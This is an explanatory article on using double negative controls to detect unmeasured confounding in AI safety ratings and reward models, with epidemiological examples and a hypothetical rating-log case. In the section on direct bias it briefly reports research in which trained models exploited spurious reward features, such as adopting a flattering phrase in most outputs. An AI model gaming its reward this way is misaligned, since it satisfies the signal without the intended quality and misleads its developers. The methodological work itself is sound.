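# Double negative controls for detecting unmeasured confounding in AI safety signals

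## What confounding and negative controls are

A double negative control design is a statistical method for estimating the effect of one variable (the exposure) on another (the outcome) when a common cause of both was not measured. It uses two more variables that are associated with the unmeasured cause. One is a negative control outcome, which the exposure cannot affect, and the other is a negative control exposure, which cannot affect the outcome. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed the method for questions such as whether air pollution raises daily deaths, where nobody can randomize the exposure or measure everything that varies with it.

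Developers of AI systems face similar questions when they train and judge their systems by safety signals, which are numbers such as an evaluator's safety rating of a response. If responses with some feature get higher ratings, the feature may have caused the difference, or those responses may differ in some other way that no one recorded. No published study appears to have applied the full two-control design to such a signal. Using the design for safety signals is a proposal based on proved mathematics and on practice borrowed from medicine.

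### Where safety signals come from

The simplest safety signal is a rating. A person or an AI model reads a request and a response, then marks the response safe or unsafe or scores it on a scale. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback, has scores from 0 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the scores for those two qualities across the dataset, which suggests how hard it is to attribute a rating to one quality of a text rather than a related one.

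A reward model is a model trained on preferences to produce such scores automatically. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. They then suppose that the rater privately assigned each response a reward, r₁ and r₂, and that the choice followed the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first response preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two responses have equal rewards, the chance of preferring the first is 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts a neural network so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all pairs. The trained network can score any response, and developers use those scores as feedback when they train another model by reinforcement learning.

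The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score on medical prompts doesn't change how well the model fits the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this point to explain why preference data determine differences in reward but not absolute levels. Raw scores pooled across prompts therefore mix real differences between responses with offsets that the preference data don't determine, and those offsets may vary with the kind of request.

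### Causal effects and confounding

Suppose a developer wants to know whether formatting a response as a numbered list makes an evaluator more likely to mark it safe. Let A = 1 for a list and A = 0 for prose, and let Y = 1 if the evaluator marks the response safe and Y = 0 otherwise. Each response has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the verdict it would get as a list, and Y(0) is the verdict it would get as prose. The causal effect for that response is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over all the responses being studied.

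Each response went out in only one format, so the developer's log holds only one of its two verdicts. The developer can therefore only compare different responses, which may answer different requests. The invented figures below cover 1,000 responses, half to routine requests and half to sensitive ones, such as questions about drug doses. The log doesn't record which are which.

| Kind of request | Lists marked safe | Prose marked safe |
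| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Sensitive | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Both together | 410 of 500 (82%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

The format makes no difference for either routine or sensitive requests. But the developer can see only the bottom row, where lists lead by 24 percentage points. This is because the system mostly writes lists for routine requests, and evaluators pass most answers to those requests regardless of format. A developer who concluded from the bottom row that lists are safer could train the system to write more of them without making it any safer.

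This is confounding, because the sensitivity of the request, U, influences both the format and the verdict, so the two are associated even though neither affects the other. If someone had recorded U, we could adjust for it by taking the rate within each kind of request and weighting it by that kind's share of all responses. For lists this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and for prose it gives the same 70%, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. This adjustment also requires both formats to occur for both kinds of request, a condition called overlap or positivity. If sensitive requests never drew a list, there would be no rate for that combination to weight.

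A causal graph draws the same reasoning as a picture. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The example has the arrows U → A and U → Y, plus the arrow in question, A → Y. Association can flow from A to Y along that last arrow and along the "back-door" path A ← U → Y. Holding U fixed blocks the back-door path. The graph also helps identify variables that should not be held fixed, because holding fixed a common *effect* of A and Y can create an association where none existed.

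Analysts usually have some recorded background variables, X, such as the language or length of the request. The standard way to draw a causal conclusion from observational data is to adjust for X and assume that nothing else confounds the comparison. In symbols, Y(a) ⟂ A | X for each value a of the treatment, where ⟂ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". This means that among requests with the same X, the format is as good as random. A randomized experiment guarantees this by design, but without one it remains an assumption, which slides from the Sentinel Initiative (2022) on negative control methods describe as "not empirically verifiable". A million more responses like those in the table would make the developer surer of the 24 points, but would not show whether the assumption holds.

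The assumption is doubtful for preference data because the people who rate the responses often also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like such answers more than other users do. Expertise then affects both what a rater sees and what that rater prefers. If nobody recorded expertise, a reward model trained on these choices may predict that jargon appeals to users in general when it appeals only to experts.

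They also simulated such a case with a version of the HH-RLHF preference dataset in which some prompts come from people testing for helpfulness and others from people testing for harmlessness. Synthetic labels let them vary how closely a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect in training, all three reward models scored just under 55% on test examples where objective and prompt type disagreed, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the match loosened. Much of that failure comes from missing overlap. The models also had the rater's objective as an input, which is seldom available in real data. When the objective is hidden, the two researchers suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring objectives from auxiliary data such as past interactions. Negative controls are also auxiliary data, but an analyst can use them without guessing the value of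 U for any particular rater or request.

### The two kinds of negative control

The term "negative control" comes from laboratory experiments. An experimenter repeats the procedure without the key ingredient, or checks a result that the treatment could not have changed. If an effect still appears, something other than the treatment produced it. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to observational research by setting two conditions. First, a negative control must have no causal link to the exposure (if it is a control outcome) or to the outcome (if it is a control exposure). Second, it must share the bias structure of the variable it stands in for, which here means having the same unmeasured confounders. A variable that meets only the first condition is useless for detecting confounding, because it would show no association whether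 or not the main comparison was confounded.

A negative control outcome, W, is a variable that U affects and the treatment, A, does not. In *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects*, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) write this as W ⟂ A | U and also require W and U to be associated. Any association between W and A must then come through U. W may be related to the main outcome, Y, in any way.

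One of their examples is a study of the earthquakes that struck near Athens in early 1981. Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues asked whether acute stress kills people with heart disease. They compared deaths in the days after a major shock with deaths in the rest of the month and in the same periods of 1980 and 1982. According to Greek Reporter, there were 5, 7 and 8 deaths from atherosclerotic heart disease on the first three days, against a usual mean of 2.6 a day. Deaths from cancer, which a few days of stress could hardly cause, did not rise. Cancer deaths are the negative control outcome here, and because they stayed flat, it is less likely that something else about those days raised recorded deaths in general. But this check only detects confounders that also affect cancer deaths. An error in registering deaths would probably have shown up in the cancer figures, while the check would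 have missed a cold snap that strained hearts without harming cancer patients.

A negative control exposure, Z, is a variable related to U that has no effect on Y or W once A and U are fixed. The formal conditions are Z ⟂ Y | (U, A) and Z ⟂ W | (U, A). Z and A may be associated, and usually are.

The classic case is the father's smoking in studies of smoking during pregnancy. Mothers who smoke may also differ from other mothers in ways that could affect the baby, such as income and diet. The father's smoking tends to go with the same circumstances, but far less of the smoke reaches the womb. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* reports that birth weight is strongly associated with the mother's smoking but not associated with the father's, which supports a real effect in the womb. It also reports that obesity in the child has similar associations with both parents' smoking. This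 casts doubt on an effect in the womb, because whatever links the father's smoking to the child's weight could also explain the link with the mother's.

*The effect of maternal pre-/early-pregnancy BMI and pregnancy smoking and alcohol*, a study of congenital heart disease that used fathers in the same way, notes that the comparison requires confounding of similar size and direction for both parents. It acknowledges that passive smoking might have some effect, though a weaker one. It also notes that pregnant women are likely to underreport smoking because of the stigma, and a difference in honesty between mothers and fathers could be mistaken for a biological difference.

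### From specificity to a pair of controls

The reasoning behind negative controls predates the term. In his 1965 address *The Environment and Disease*, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. One was specificity, the degree to which an exposure goes with one particular disease and no others. His example was the nickel refiners of South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938 and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with one and a fraction of one expected from national rates. Deaths from causes other than cancer came to 67, compared with 72 expected. If poverty or poor record-keeping had explained the cancers, we would expect the other deaths to be high as well.

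Many epidemiologists disliked the criterion. Smoking causes a long list of diseases, and in 1958 Joseph Berkson used that lack of specificity to argue that it did not cause lung cancer. Mervyn Susser later called arguments that demand specificity "fallacious, if not absurd". The philosopher Blanchard (2022), in *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, replies that Hill never demanded it. Hill himself pointed out that milk can carry scarlet fever, typhoid and several other infections, and warned against giving the criterion too much weight. Blanchard argues that specificity is useful as a check on confounding, especially by social circumstances, which tend to affect many outcomes at once. In Noel Weiss's example, if people who wear bicycle helmets have fewer head injuries only because they ride carefully, they should also have fewer broken arms.

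The broken arm in that argument serves as a negative control outcome, but the argument includes no rule for choosing one. In 1989, Paul Rosenbaum proposed that researchers test for hidden bias with outcomes on which the exposure's effect is already known. In 2010, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues made "negative control" a standard term in epidemiology and set out the two conditions that Bots and colleagues still use.

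Most of this work aimed to detect confounding, not to remove it. From about 2014, several groups tried to correct estimates with either control outcomes or control exposures, but not both, and they needed strong assumptions. One method assumed that the treatment shifts every individual's outcome by the same amount. A single control outcome requires such strong assumptions because, as Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed, it may not determine the sign of the effect even in a simple linear model with normally distributed variables.

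Their 2018 paper used one control of each kind. With the control exposure, they could learn how U's influence on W relates to its influence on Y, which they express as a "bridge function". Under further conditions, this is enough to recover the average effect. They applied the method to fine-particle air pollution and daily deaths. A standard analysis found a significant short-term effect, but the estimate shrank toward zero after the adjustment. Later papers, such as *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, used the pair of controls in other settings.

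### Notation

The letters below match those in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020).

| Letter | Role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Treatment, or exposure | List format; the mother's smoking |
| Y | Outcome | The evaluator's verdict; birth weight |
| X | Measured covariates | Language and length of the request |
| U | Unmeasured confounder | Sensitivity of the request |
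| W | Negative control outcome | Cancer deaths after the earthquake |
| Z | Negative control exposure | The father's smoking |

Other authors assign the letters differently. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen use X for the treatment and V for the covariates. Bots and colleagues swap the letters for the two controls, using Z for the control outcome and W for the control exposure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use X for the prompt, Y for a response, Z for a set of features of the text and C for the confounder. Readers should check which variable the treatment cannot affect before copying a formula from one of these works.

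## Stating the causal question behind a safety signal

Confounding is a property of a comparison, so we can't say whether a safety rating is confounded until we specify what is being compared. One set of ratings allows many comparisons. Suppose a company randomly assigns each incoming request to one of two model versions and has people rate the responses. The difference in average rating between the versions is unconfounded because the assignment was random. For the same ratings, the difference between responses with and without warnings may be badly confounded, because warnings appear more often in answers to some kinds of request.

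To ask an answerable causal question, an analyst has to name the unit, the treatment (A), the outcome (Y) and the suspected confounder (U). The unit is whatever has one value of A and one value of Y, such as a response or a whole trained model. The choice of unit affects which variables can be confounders. For example, the subject of the request could be a confounder if the unit is a single response, but not if the unit is a pair of responses to the same request, because both responses share that subject. The analyst has to name U because controls chosen to detect confounding by the hazard in a request won't detect confounding that arises because stricter raters work the night shift.

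### Three questions about one score

People who call a safety score confounded may be asking any of three questions. One is whether a feature of a response causes a higher score, as in the earlier example of lists and prose. The units for this question are responses, and a busy system logs many of them.

Another causal question is whether a feature of the training data changes a model's safety score. The unit here is a trained model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that received either safety-related text or ordinary web text late in pretraining. The safety corpus had only 219 million tokens (word fragments), so the researchers repeated it to fill a budget of 500 million. Any difference between the models might have come from the repetition rather than the content. Another model, trained on a single pass, reproduced most of the effect.

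An auditor who compares models from different companies can't order another training run and has only a few, noisy units. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, whose safety measurements varied even with the random seed. But all 150 came from two base models and two datasets, so they provide little variation to learn from. General capability is an obvious candidate for U when comparing models across companies. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Ren and colleagues showing that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. If companies that filter their data carefully also train more capable models, filtering will be associated with higher safety scores even if it has no effect on them.

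The remaining question is whether the score tracks real safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses terms from psychological testing to describe this. A score's construct is the attribute it should measure, and a score that no longer tracks its construct has lost construct validity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which test prompts stand in for the abstract idea of safety and numbers then stand in for the model's behavior on those prompts.

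Validity can fail even when the raters are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 blinded comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two AI answers. The clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was near the bottom of the preference ranking. These rates are not directly comparable because the models did not all face the same cases. Comparing answers within each pair avoids that problem. In that analysis, surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the harmlessness and accuracy ratings.

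A double negative control design can address the questions about response features and training data, because both concern how Y would change if A changed. It can't establish that the score is valid, because it takes the score as given and doesn't compare it with the harm it should reflect. For example, an analysis could correctly find that warnings raise a rating by half a point, whether the warnings protect users or only make the response look responsible. An analyst with a better measure of harm can use it as Y, but that measure still needs separate justification.

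### A running example

A hypothetical company has an assistant that answers requests from the public. Hired raters read each logged request with its response and rate the response for safety. The company wants to know whether cautionary language raises the rating. The unit of analysis is one logged request with its response.

| Letter | Variable |
| --- | --- |
| A | Amount of cautionary language in the response, such as warnings and advice to see a professional |
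| Y | Safety rating of the response |
| U | How plainly the request signals its hazard, which nobody recorded |
| W | A separate rater's score for a fixed reference model's answer to the same request |
| Z | Risk score from an automatic input filter, hidden from the raters |
| X | Recorded covariates, such as the language, length and topic of the request |

One user might ask which cleaning products should not be stored together, while another asks which combination of the same products gives off the most gas. The assistant includes more warnings in its answer to the second user, but the second question also makes raters wary, so they would give almost any answer to it a lower rating. Across the log, warnings could then be correlated with lower ratings even if every warning raised the rating of the response that contained it.

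In the causal graph, U has arrows to A, Y, W and Z. The effect being studied is the arrow from A to Y, and the back-door path is A ← U → Y. Z may have an arrow to A, which is likely if the assistant receives the filter's score and adds warnings when the score is high. X may have arrows to all the other observed variables. W and Y may share causes other than U.

The method depends on three arrows being absent. A has no arrow to W, because the reference model writes its answer without access to the logged response and a different person rates that answer. Z has no arrow to Y or W, because neither rater sees the filter's score and the reference model doesn't receive it. Each absence is an assumption about how the company runs its systems, and an ordinary engineering decision could make it false.

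The log contains the text of every request, so grading each request for hazard is possible and worth doing. But the grade would be an imperfect measure of U, which is what the assistant and the raters responded to, and adjusting for an imperfect measure usually removes only part of the confounding. W and Z are also imperfect measures of U, but the two-control method never treats either of them as U itself.

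### Confounding and direct bias

Suppose raters like warnings and give a higher rating to any response that has one. Adding a warning would then raise the rating, so this effect is part of the arrow from A to Y and isn't confounding, though many people would call the ratings biased. Even a perfect double negative control analysis would report the effect rather than remove it. To remove it, the company needs new instructions for raters or a different score. Confounding requires fixing the comparison instead, and the ratings themselves may be sound.

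Direct liking is easiest to see when all the responses being compared answer the same request. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the same person rated all the answers. Within those sets, ratings tracked length, formatting and refusal language at least as closely as they tracked text measures of the qualities a survey had asked participants about. Differences in the request or the rater can't explain this result, but other differences between the responses could.

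*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of responses to the same query, with one response rewritten to add a feature such as jargon or vagueness. The reward models' preferences for the rewritten responses differed from human preferences by more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, but by only about 15% for structured formatting.

Much of the literature on AI feedback uses "confounder" or "spurious correlation" for both problems. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a graph in which a factor such as length has an arrow straight to the human label, which is direct bias. Their flattery experiment has a different structure. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time, so the phrase was correlated with correctness but did not affect which answer counted as chosen.

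After training with an ordinary reward model, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.67% of test prompts. The best version of their method, which penalizes rewards that vary with the unwanted feature, cut this to 19.78%. The penalty works on both structures because it doesn't distinguish between them. That could be a problem for the invented company. If warnings are correlated with hazardous requests, making rewards independent of warnings may also erase real differences between answers to hazardous and harmless requests.

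Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use "confounder" in yet another sense, to mean a bias that several AI judges share, such as a preference for long answers, which makes them agree for reasons other than quality. Their problem has no treatment. *CARE* aims to recover each answer's quality from many scores, and by default it assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. *VoirDire* (2026) points out that judges' scores alone cannot show whether agreement comes from quality or from surface features, so it alters the surface features and measures how the scores change.

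### Why one feature of a text is hard to isolate

A response with more warnings usually differs in other ways too. It may be longer, for example, or leave out a step. Such differences can be closely linked. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was also the one built to be better. The researchers then had weaker texts regenerated to be longer than the excellent ones and asked returning annotators to judge again. This still did not isolate a bias toward length, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and the regeneration may have changed its quality.

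Correlated features also make it harder to learn which of them matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback by defining the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities across sets. They then tested the models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on those pairs was 64.5% when the training correlation was 0 and 57.8% when it was 0.9. Accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

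We can tell how much each quality counts only from pairs in which one member is better on one quality and worse on the other. If the differences in the two qualities are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This share is 50% when ρ is 0 and about 14% when ρ is 0.9.

An analyst can't adjust for everything else in the text, because the text determines the treatment. As *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out, once the whole text is given, the probability that it has the feature is either 0 or 1, so overlap fails and there is nothing left to compare. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show in *The Confounder Trap* that adjusting for a numerical summary of the text also limits overlap, and more so the better the summary predicts the treatment. If R is the lowest error rate with which any classifier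 could recover the treatment from the summary, the share of documents with a probability of treatment between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. For example, if a classifier can use the summary to tell responses with warnings from those without at an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of responses have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

They recommend removing the words that define the treatment before computing the summary. In their example of product reviews, this means blanking out "loved" and "hated" but keeping "book" and "movie". Erasing everything that predicts the treatment would remove too much, because confounders predict it as well.

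The analyst must also decide what changing A would mean. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) separates the property a writer intends from the property a reader perceives. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that latent properties of a text require a measurement model, a rule for assigning a value of A to the text. For the invented company, one treatment is adding warnings while leaving every other sentence unchanged. Another is instructing the assistant to be more cautious, which may also remove detail from the answer. The effects of these two treatments on the rating can differ in size and even in sign.

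W and Z don't settle this choice. Both depend on the request, so they can carry information about its hazard, but not about a step that the assistant happened to leave out of one response and not out of another response to the same request. If such omissions go with warnings, the estimated effect of warnings will include the effect of the omissions. The company could rewrite responses to vary only the warnings, or accept that its estimate is for warnings together with whatever usually comes with them.

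### What confounding does to a reward model

The HH-RLHF simulation by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in which raters judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, also shows how the damage grows as the link between raters and requests gets stronger. The researchers set ρ, the probability that the prompt type matched the rater's objective, at six levels from 0.5 (no link) to 1.0 (a perfect link). They drew 30,000 training examples at each level, half for each objective, and trained three kinds of reward model on text representations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

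The Base model took the objective as an additional input. The Multihead model computed a shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective. The Adversarial model added a network that was trained to predict the objective from that representation, while the representation was trained to make the prediction less accurate. The table gives test accuracy in percent for four of the six levels. In "mismatched" examples, the objective and the prompt type disagree.

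| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Adversarial, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.4 |

As the link grew stronger, the Base model got worse on mismatched examples and better on matched ones. A developer who tested it on data collected in the same way as the training data would have seen accuracy rise from about 60% to 64% and concluded that nothing was wrong. The Adversarial design helped most when the link was of intermediate strength, beating Base by 3 points at ρ = 0.9. It did worst of all at ρ = 1.0, where the training data had no mismatched examples. Unlike these researchers, the invented company has no column for the confounder in its data.

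*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) tests a case where the day of the week is the confounder. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, posts from Mondays get higher scores than posts from Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small language model, first to imitate answers and then to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The share of outputs containing "Happy" was 13.7% after imitation, close to the one in seven days that are Mondays, and rose to 21.2% after preference training.

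No voter had seen the phrase, so it can't have affected any votes. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won only slightly more often than it lost (958 times to 887), and the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that preference training can amplify a weak association than it is that weekdays are an important confounder.

### Adjusting for recorded confounders

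Loghmani also proposes a correction, DeconfoundLM, for confounders that someone has recorded. It assumes that the outcome is a sum:

Y = g(text and other features) + h(C) + noise,

where C stands for the recorded confounders. The analyst estimates h, subtracts it from every outcome and trains the reward model on what remains. In the main experiments, Loghmani estimated h with an instrumental variable, which is a variable that shifts the confounder and affects the outcome only through it.

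The test used simulated popularity scores for sports headlines. A headline's true quality was its sentiment, s, and the observed outcome was s + 0.1p + noise, where p was the popularity of the topic. In the harder of two scenarios, p itself contained the term −10.5s, which made sadder news more popular. Substituting this gives −0.05s plus other terms, so the observed outcome had only a weak, negative relationship with quality. A model trained on that outcome wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.493, barely above the 0.476 it had before reward training. DeconfoundLM reached 0.850, and training on the true quality plus noise reached 0.881. Giving the reward model p as an extra input yielded only 0.494 or 0.521, depending on where p was added, so recording a confounder is evidently not enough if the model uses it badly.

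In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adjust for the helpful or harmless task in HH-RLHF and for the forum in a dataset of Reddit posts. They insert a value of the confounder into the prompt and average the training loss over several values. The largest of their three models ranked 64.5% of held-out pairs correctly on the Reddit data, up from 58.6%, and 62.9% on HH-RLHF, up from 60.2%.

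Those gains may not come from causal adjustment. A true adjustment would estimate preferences separately within each forum and then average them. The published algorithm instead combines each recorded preference with randomly drawn forums, including forums whose members never voted on that pair. This may mostly teach the model to ignore the forum label.

Both methods rest on the assumption that the recorded variables include every important confounder, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that latent ones would leave their adjustment incomplete. A simple linear model for the invented company shows what remains. Suppose that

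Y = βA + γU + (terms in X) + noise,

where β is the effect of cautionary language. If an analyst adjusts for X in a linear regression, the estimated effect approaches β + γδ, where δ is the amount by which U rises with A once X is held fixed. Here γ is negative, because raters mark down answers to plainly hazardous requests, and δ is positive, because those requests draw more warnings. The estimate is therefore too low.

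Recording the topic reduces δ only if topic accounts for some of the link between hazard and warnings. Some requests about cleaning products will still be innocent and others alarming. Adjustment can even increase δ. If the assistant writes more warnings in some languages than in others for reasons unrelated to hazard, holding language fixed removes that variation from A, and hazard accounts for a larger share of what is left. The analyst can't detect any of this from X, A and Y alone, because a different β with no confounding could produce the same data.

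## Using one negative control to detect confounding

One extra variable can provide evidence of confounding that X, A and Y alone cannot. Researchers led by Ranjiv Khush found slightly more diarrhea among children in rural southern India whose water had higher concentrations of *E. coli*. These children also had more coughs and congestion, which the bacteria are unlikely to cause. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen take this as a sign that confounding explains at least part of the link between *E. coli* and diarrhea. The invented company can check its log in the same way. If warnings in the assistant's responses are associated with lower scores for the reference model's answers, something other than the warnings must explain the association.

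### Running the check

Bots and colleagues advise analysts to first name the bias they suspect and predict its direction. The company suspects that plainly hazardous requests draw more warnings and lower ratings, so it should expect the reference answers to score lower on requests that draw more warnings. An association in the opposite direction would point to some other problem.

The analyst next chooses a control by listing variables that the treatment cannot affect (or, for a control exposure, variables that cannot affect the outcome) and asking which of them share the suspected confounders. For drug studies, Bots and colleagues suggest checking product labels, trials and case reports to rule out a causal link. Shared confounding is harder to establish because no test can confirm it, and few controls share every confounder. Bots and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which confounders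 the control must share, and whether their effects must match in size or only in direction. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, however, 43.5% did not name the type of bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

The analyst must also decide in advance what will count as a null result. A good rule is to pick a range of values too small to matter and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. This is better than requiring only that the result not be statistically significant, because a small enough study will nearly always meet that requirement.

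The analyst then repeats the main analysis with the control. If the company's main analysis regresses the rating Y on warnings A and covariates X, the outcome-side check regresses W on A and X, using the same responses and the same form of model. The exposure-side check regresses Y on Z, A and X. It must include A because a high filter score may lead the assistant to add warnings, which may change the rating. Without A, the coefficient on Z would include that effect.

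Bots and colleagues provide one checklist for planning the check and another for reporting it. Readers can use the reporting checklist to judge someone else's analysis.

Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen ran this kind of check in a study of whether fine-particle pollution raises deaths on the same day, using 2,621 days of data from Philadelphia. Their control outcome was the number of deaths on the previous day. They regressed its square root on the current day's pollution and the next day's, adjusting for temperature, ozone, season and earlier pollution. The coefficient was −0.0040 for the current day (95% interval −0.0073 to −0.0007) and 0.0041 for the next day (0.0011 to 0.0071). Pollution can't cause deaths that have already happened, so they concluded that the adjustment had missed a confounder.

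### What each control can show

The linear model from the previous section makes it easier to interpret the two checks. There, the estimate approached β + γδ, where β is the effect of warnings, γ is the effect of U on the rating, and δ is the amount by which U rises with A once X is held fixed. Suppose that the control outcome follows a similar model without A:

W = λU + (terms in X) + noise.

Let η be the amount by which U rises with Z once A and X are held fixed. In large samples the regressions then give these coefficients:

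| Regression | Coefficient | Value it approaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y on A and X (main analysis) | on A | β + γδ |
| W on A and X | on A | λδ |
| Y on Z, A and X | on Z | γη |

Confounding requires a U linked to both the treatment and the outcome, and each negative control detects only one of these links. If λδ isn't zero, then δ isn't zero, so some U is linked to the treatment. An association between warnings and reference scores shows that requests with more warnings differ from the others, but the difference might not affect ratings of the assistant's own answers. If γη isn't zero, some U is linked to the outcome. An association between the filter's score and the ratings shows that something about the requests affects the ratings, but it might not affect how many warnings the assistant gives.

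Finding both associations doesn't prove that U confounds the effect of warnings, because U may have several parts. Suppose that slang in a request makes the assistant add warnings and makes the reference model misread the question, but has no effect on how raters judge the assistant's answers. Suppose also that gruesome wording raises the filter's score and lowers the ratings, but neither the wording nor the score affects the assistant's behavior. If slang and gruesome wording occur independently, both checks will find an association. Yet neither feature is a confounder, because neither influences both the warnings and how raters judge the answers.

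The table also shows how to set the range for a null result. The bias in the main analysis is γ/λ times the coefficient in the outcome-side check. If the company can tolerate a bias of 0.2 points and believes that hazard moves the reference score half as much as it moves the rating, the control coefficient must lie within 0.1 of zero. If A and W both have a standard deviation of 1 after adjustment for X, a 95% interval extends about 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate. With 400 responses that is 0.098, so the interval would almost never fit within the range, even without confounding. With 10,000 responses it is 0.02, which is precise enough. But the calculation depends on a guess about γ/λ that data on W, A and X can't confirm.

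### False alarms and missed confounding

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue in *Negative controls* that these checks can both raise false alarms and miss real confounding. Selection can cause false alarms. To save money, the company might send a request to raters only if the assistant's response contained warnings or an automatic check flagged the reference answer as unsafe. Every rated request whose response had no warnings would then have a flagged reference answer. Among rated requests, warnings would therefore be associated with higher reference scores, even if the two were unrelated across all requests.

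Measurement error can do the same. Raters who see the assistant's response next to the reference answer may mark the reference answer down for lacking warnings that the response includes. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (2025) discusses a related problem in medicine, where a treatment can change how often doctors detect an outcome. It warns that an analyst can attribute an association to this bias only if the bias is the main concern and confounding is secondary. For the same reason, an analyst can attribute an association to confounding only if confounding is the main concern and measurement error is secondary.

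A control exposure can also pick up the real effect. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, defend their finding against a placebo test of this kind. They had dated each scientist's adoption of AI writing tools to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet replaced the detector with uninformative flags, got a similar rise in output, and concluded that the dating rule had produced the rise. Kusumegi and colleagues reply that any flag is more likely to hit people in months when they publish a lot. Scientists whom the detector had classed as adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo adopters as expected by chance, so the placebo carried part of any real association. When they matched the random flags to the detector's flagging rate, the detector's estimate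 was still 0.119 log points higher (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169). They don't claim that this excess is causal. The company can therefore safely use a control exposure correlated with A only if its analysis holds A fixed and measures it well.

Confounding can also go unnoticed when two biases cancel in the control but not in the main analysis. Suppose each extra unit of warnings is associated with 0.5 units more hazard and 0.5 units more technical detail in the request. Each unit of hazard lowers the reference score by 1, and each unit of technical detail raises it by 1 because the reference model handles technical questions carefully, so the control coefficient is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If each unit of hazard lowers the rating by 1 but each unit of technical detail raises it by only 0.2, the main estimate has a bias of −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4.

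Even without cancellation, a finite sample can't prove that an association is exactly zero. In Boston, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen found no clear association between the current day's pollution and the previous day's deaths, but the interval (−0.0028 to 0.0048) allowed for one slightly larger than the association in Philadelphia, though in the opposite direction. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a large sample doesn't fully solve this problem, because a bias too small to detect in the control may accompany a substantial bias in the main analysis.

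Some errors weaken real associations instead of creating false ones. If the company's software often miscounts warnings, the company will probably underestimate their effect. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at revealing such errors, and that a positive control, where the analyst knows an effect exists, may work better.

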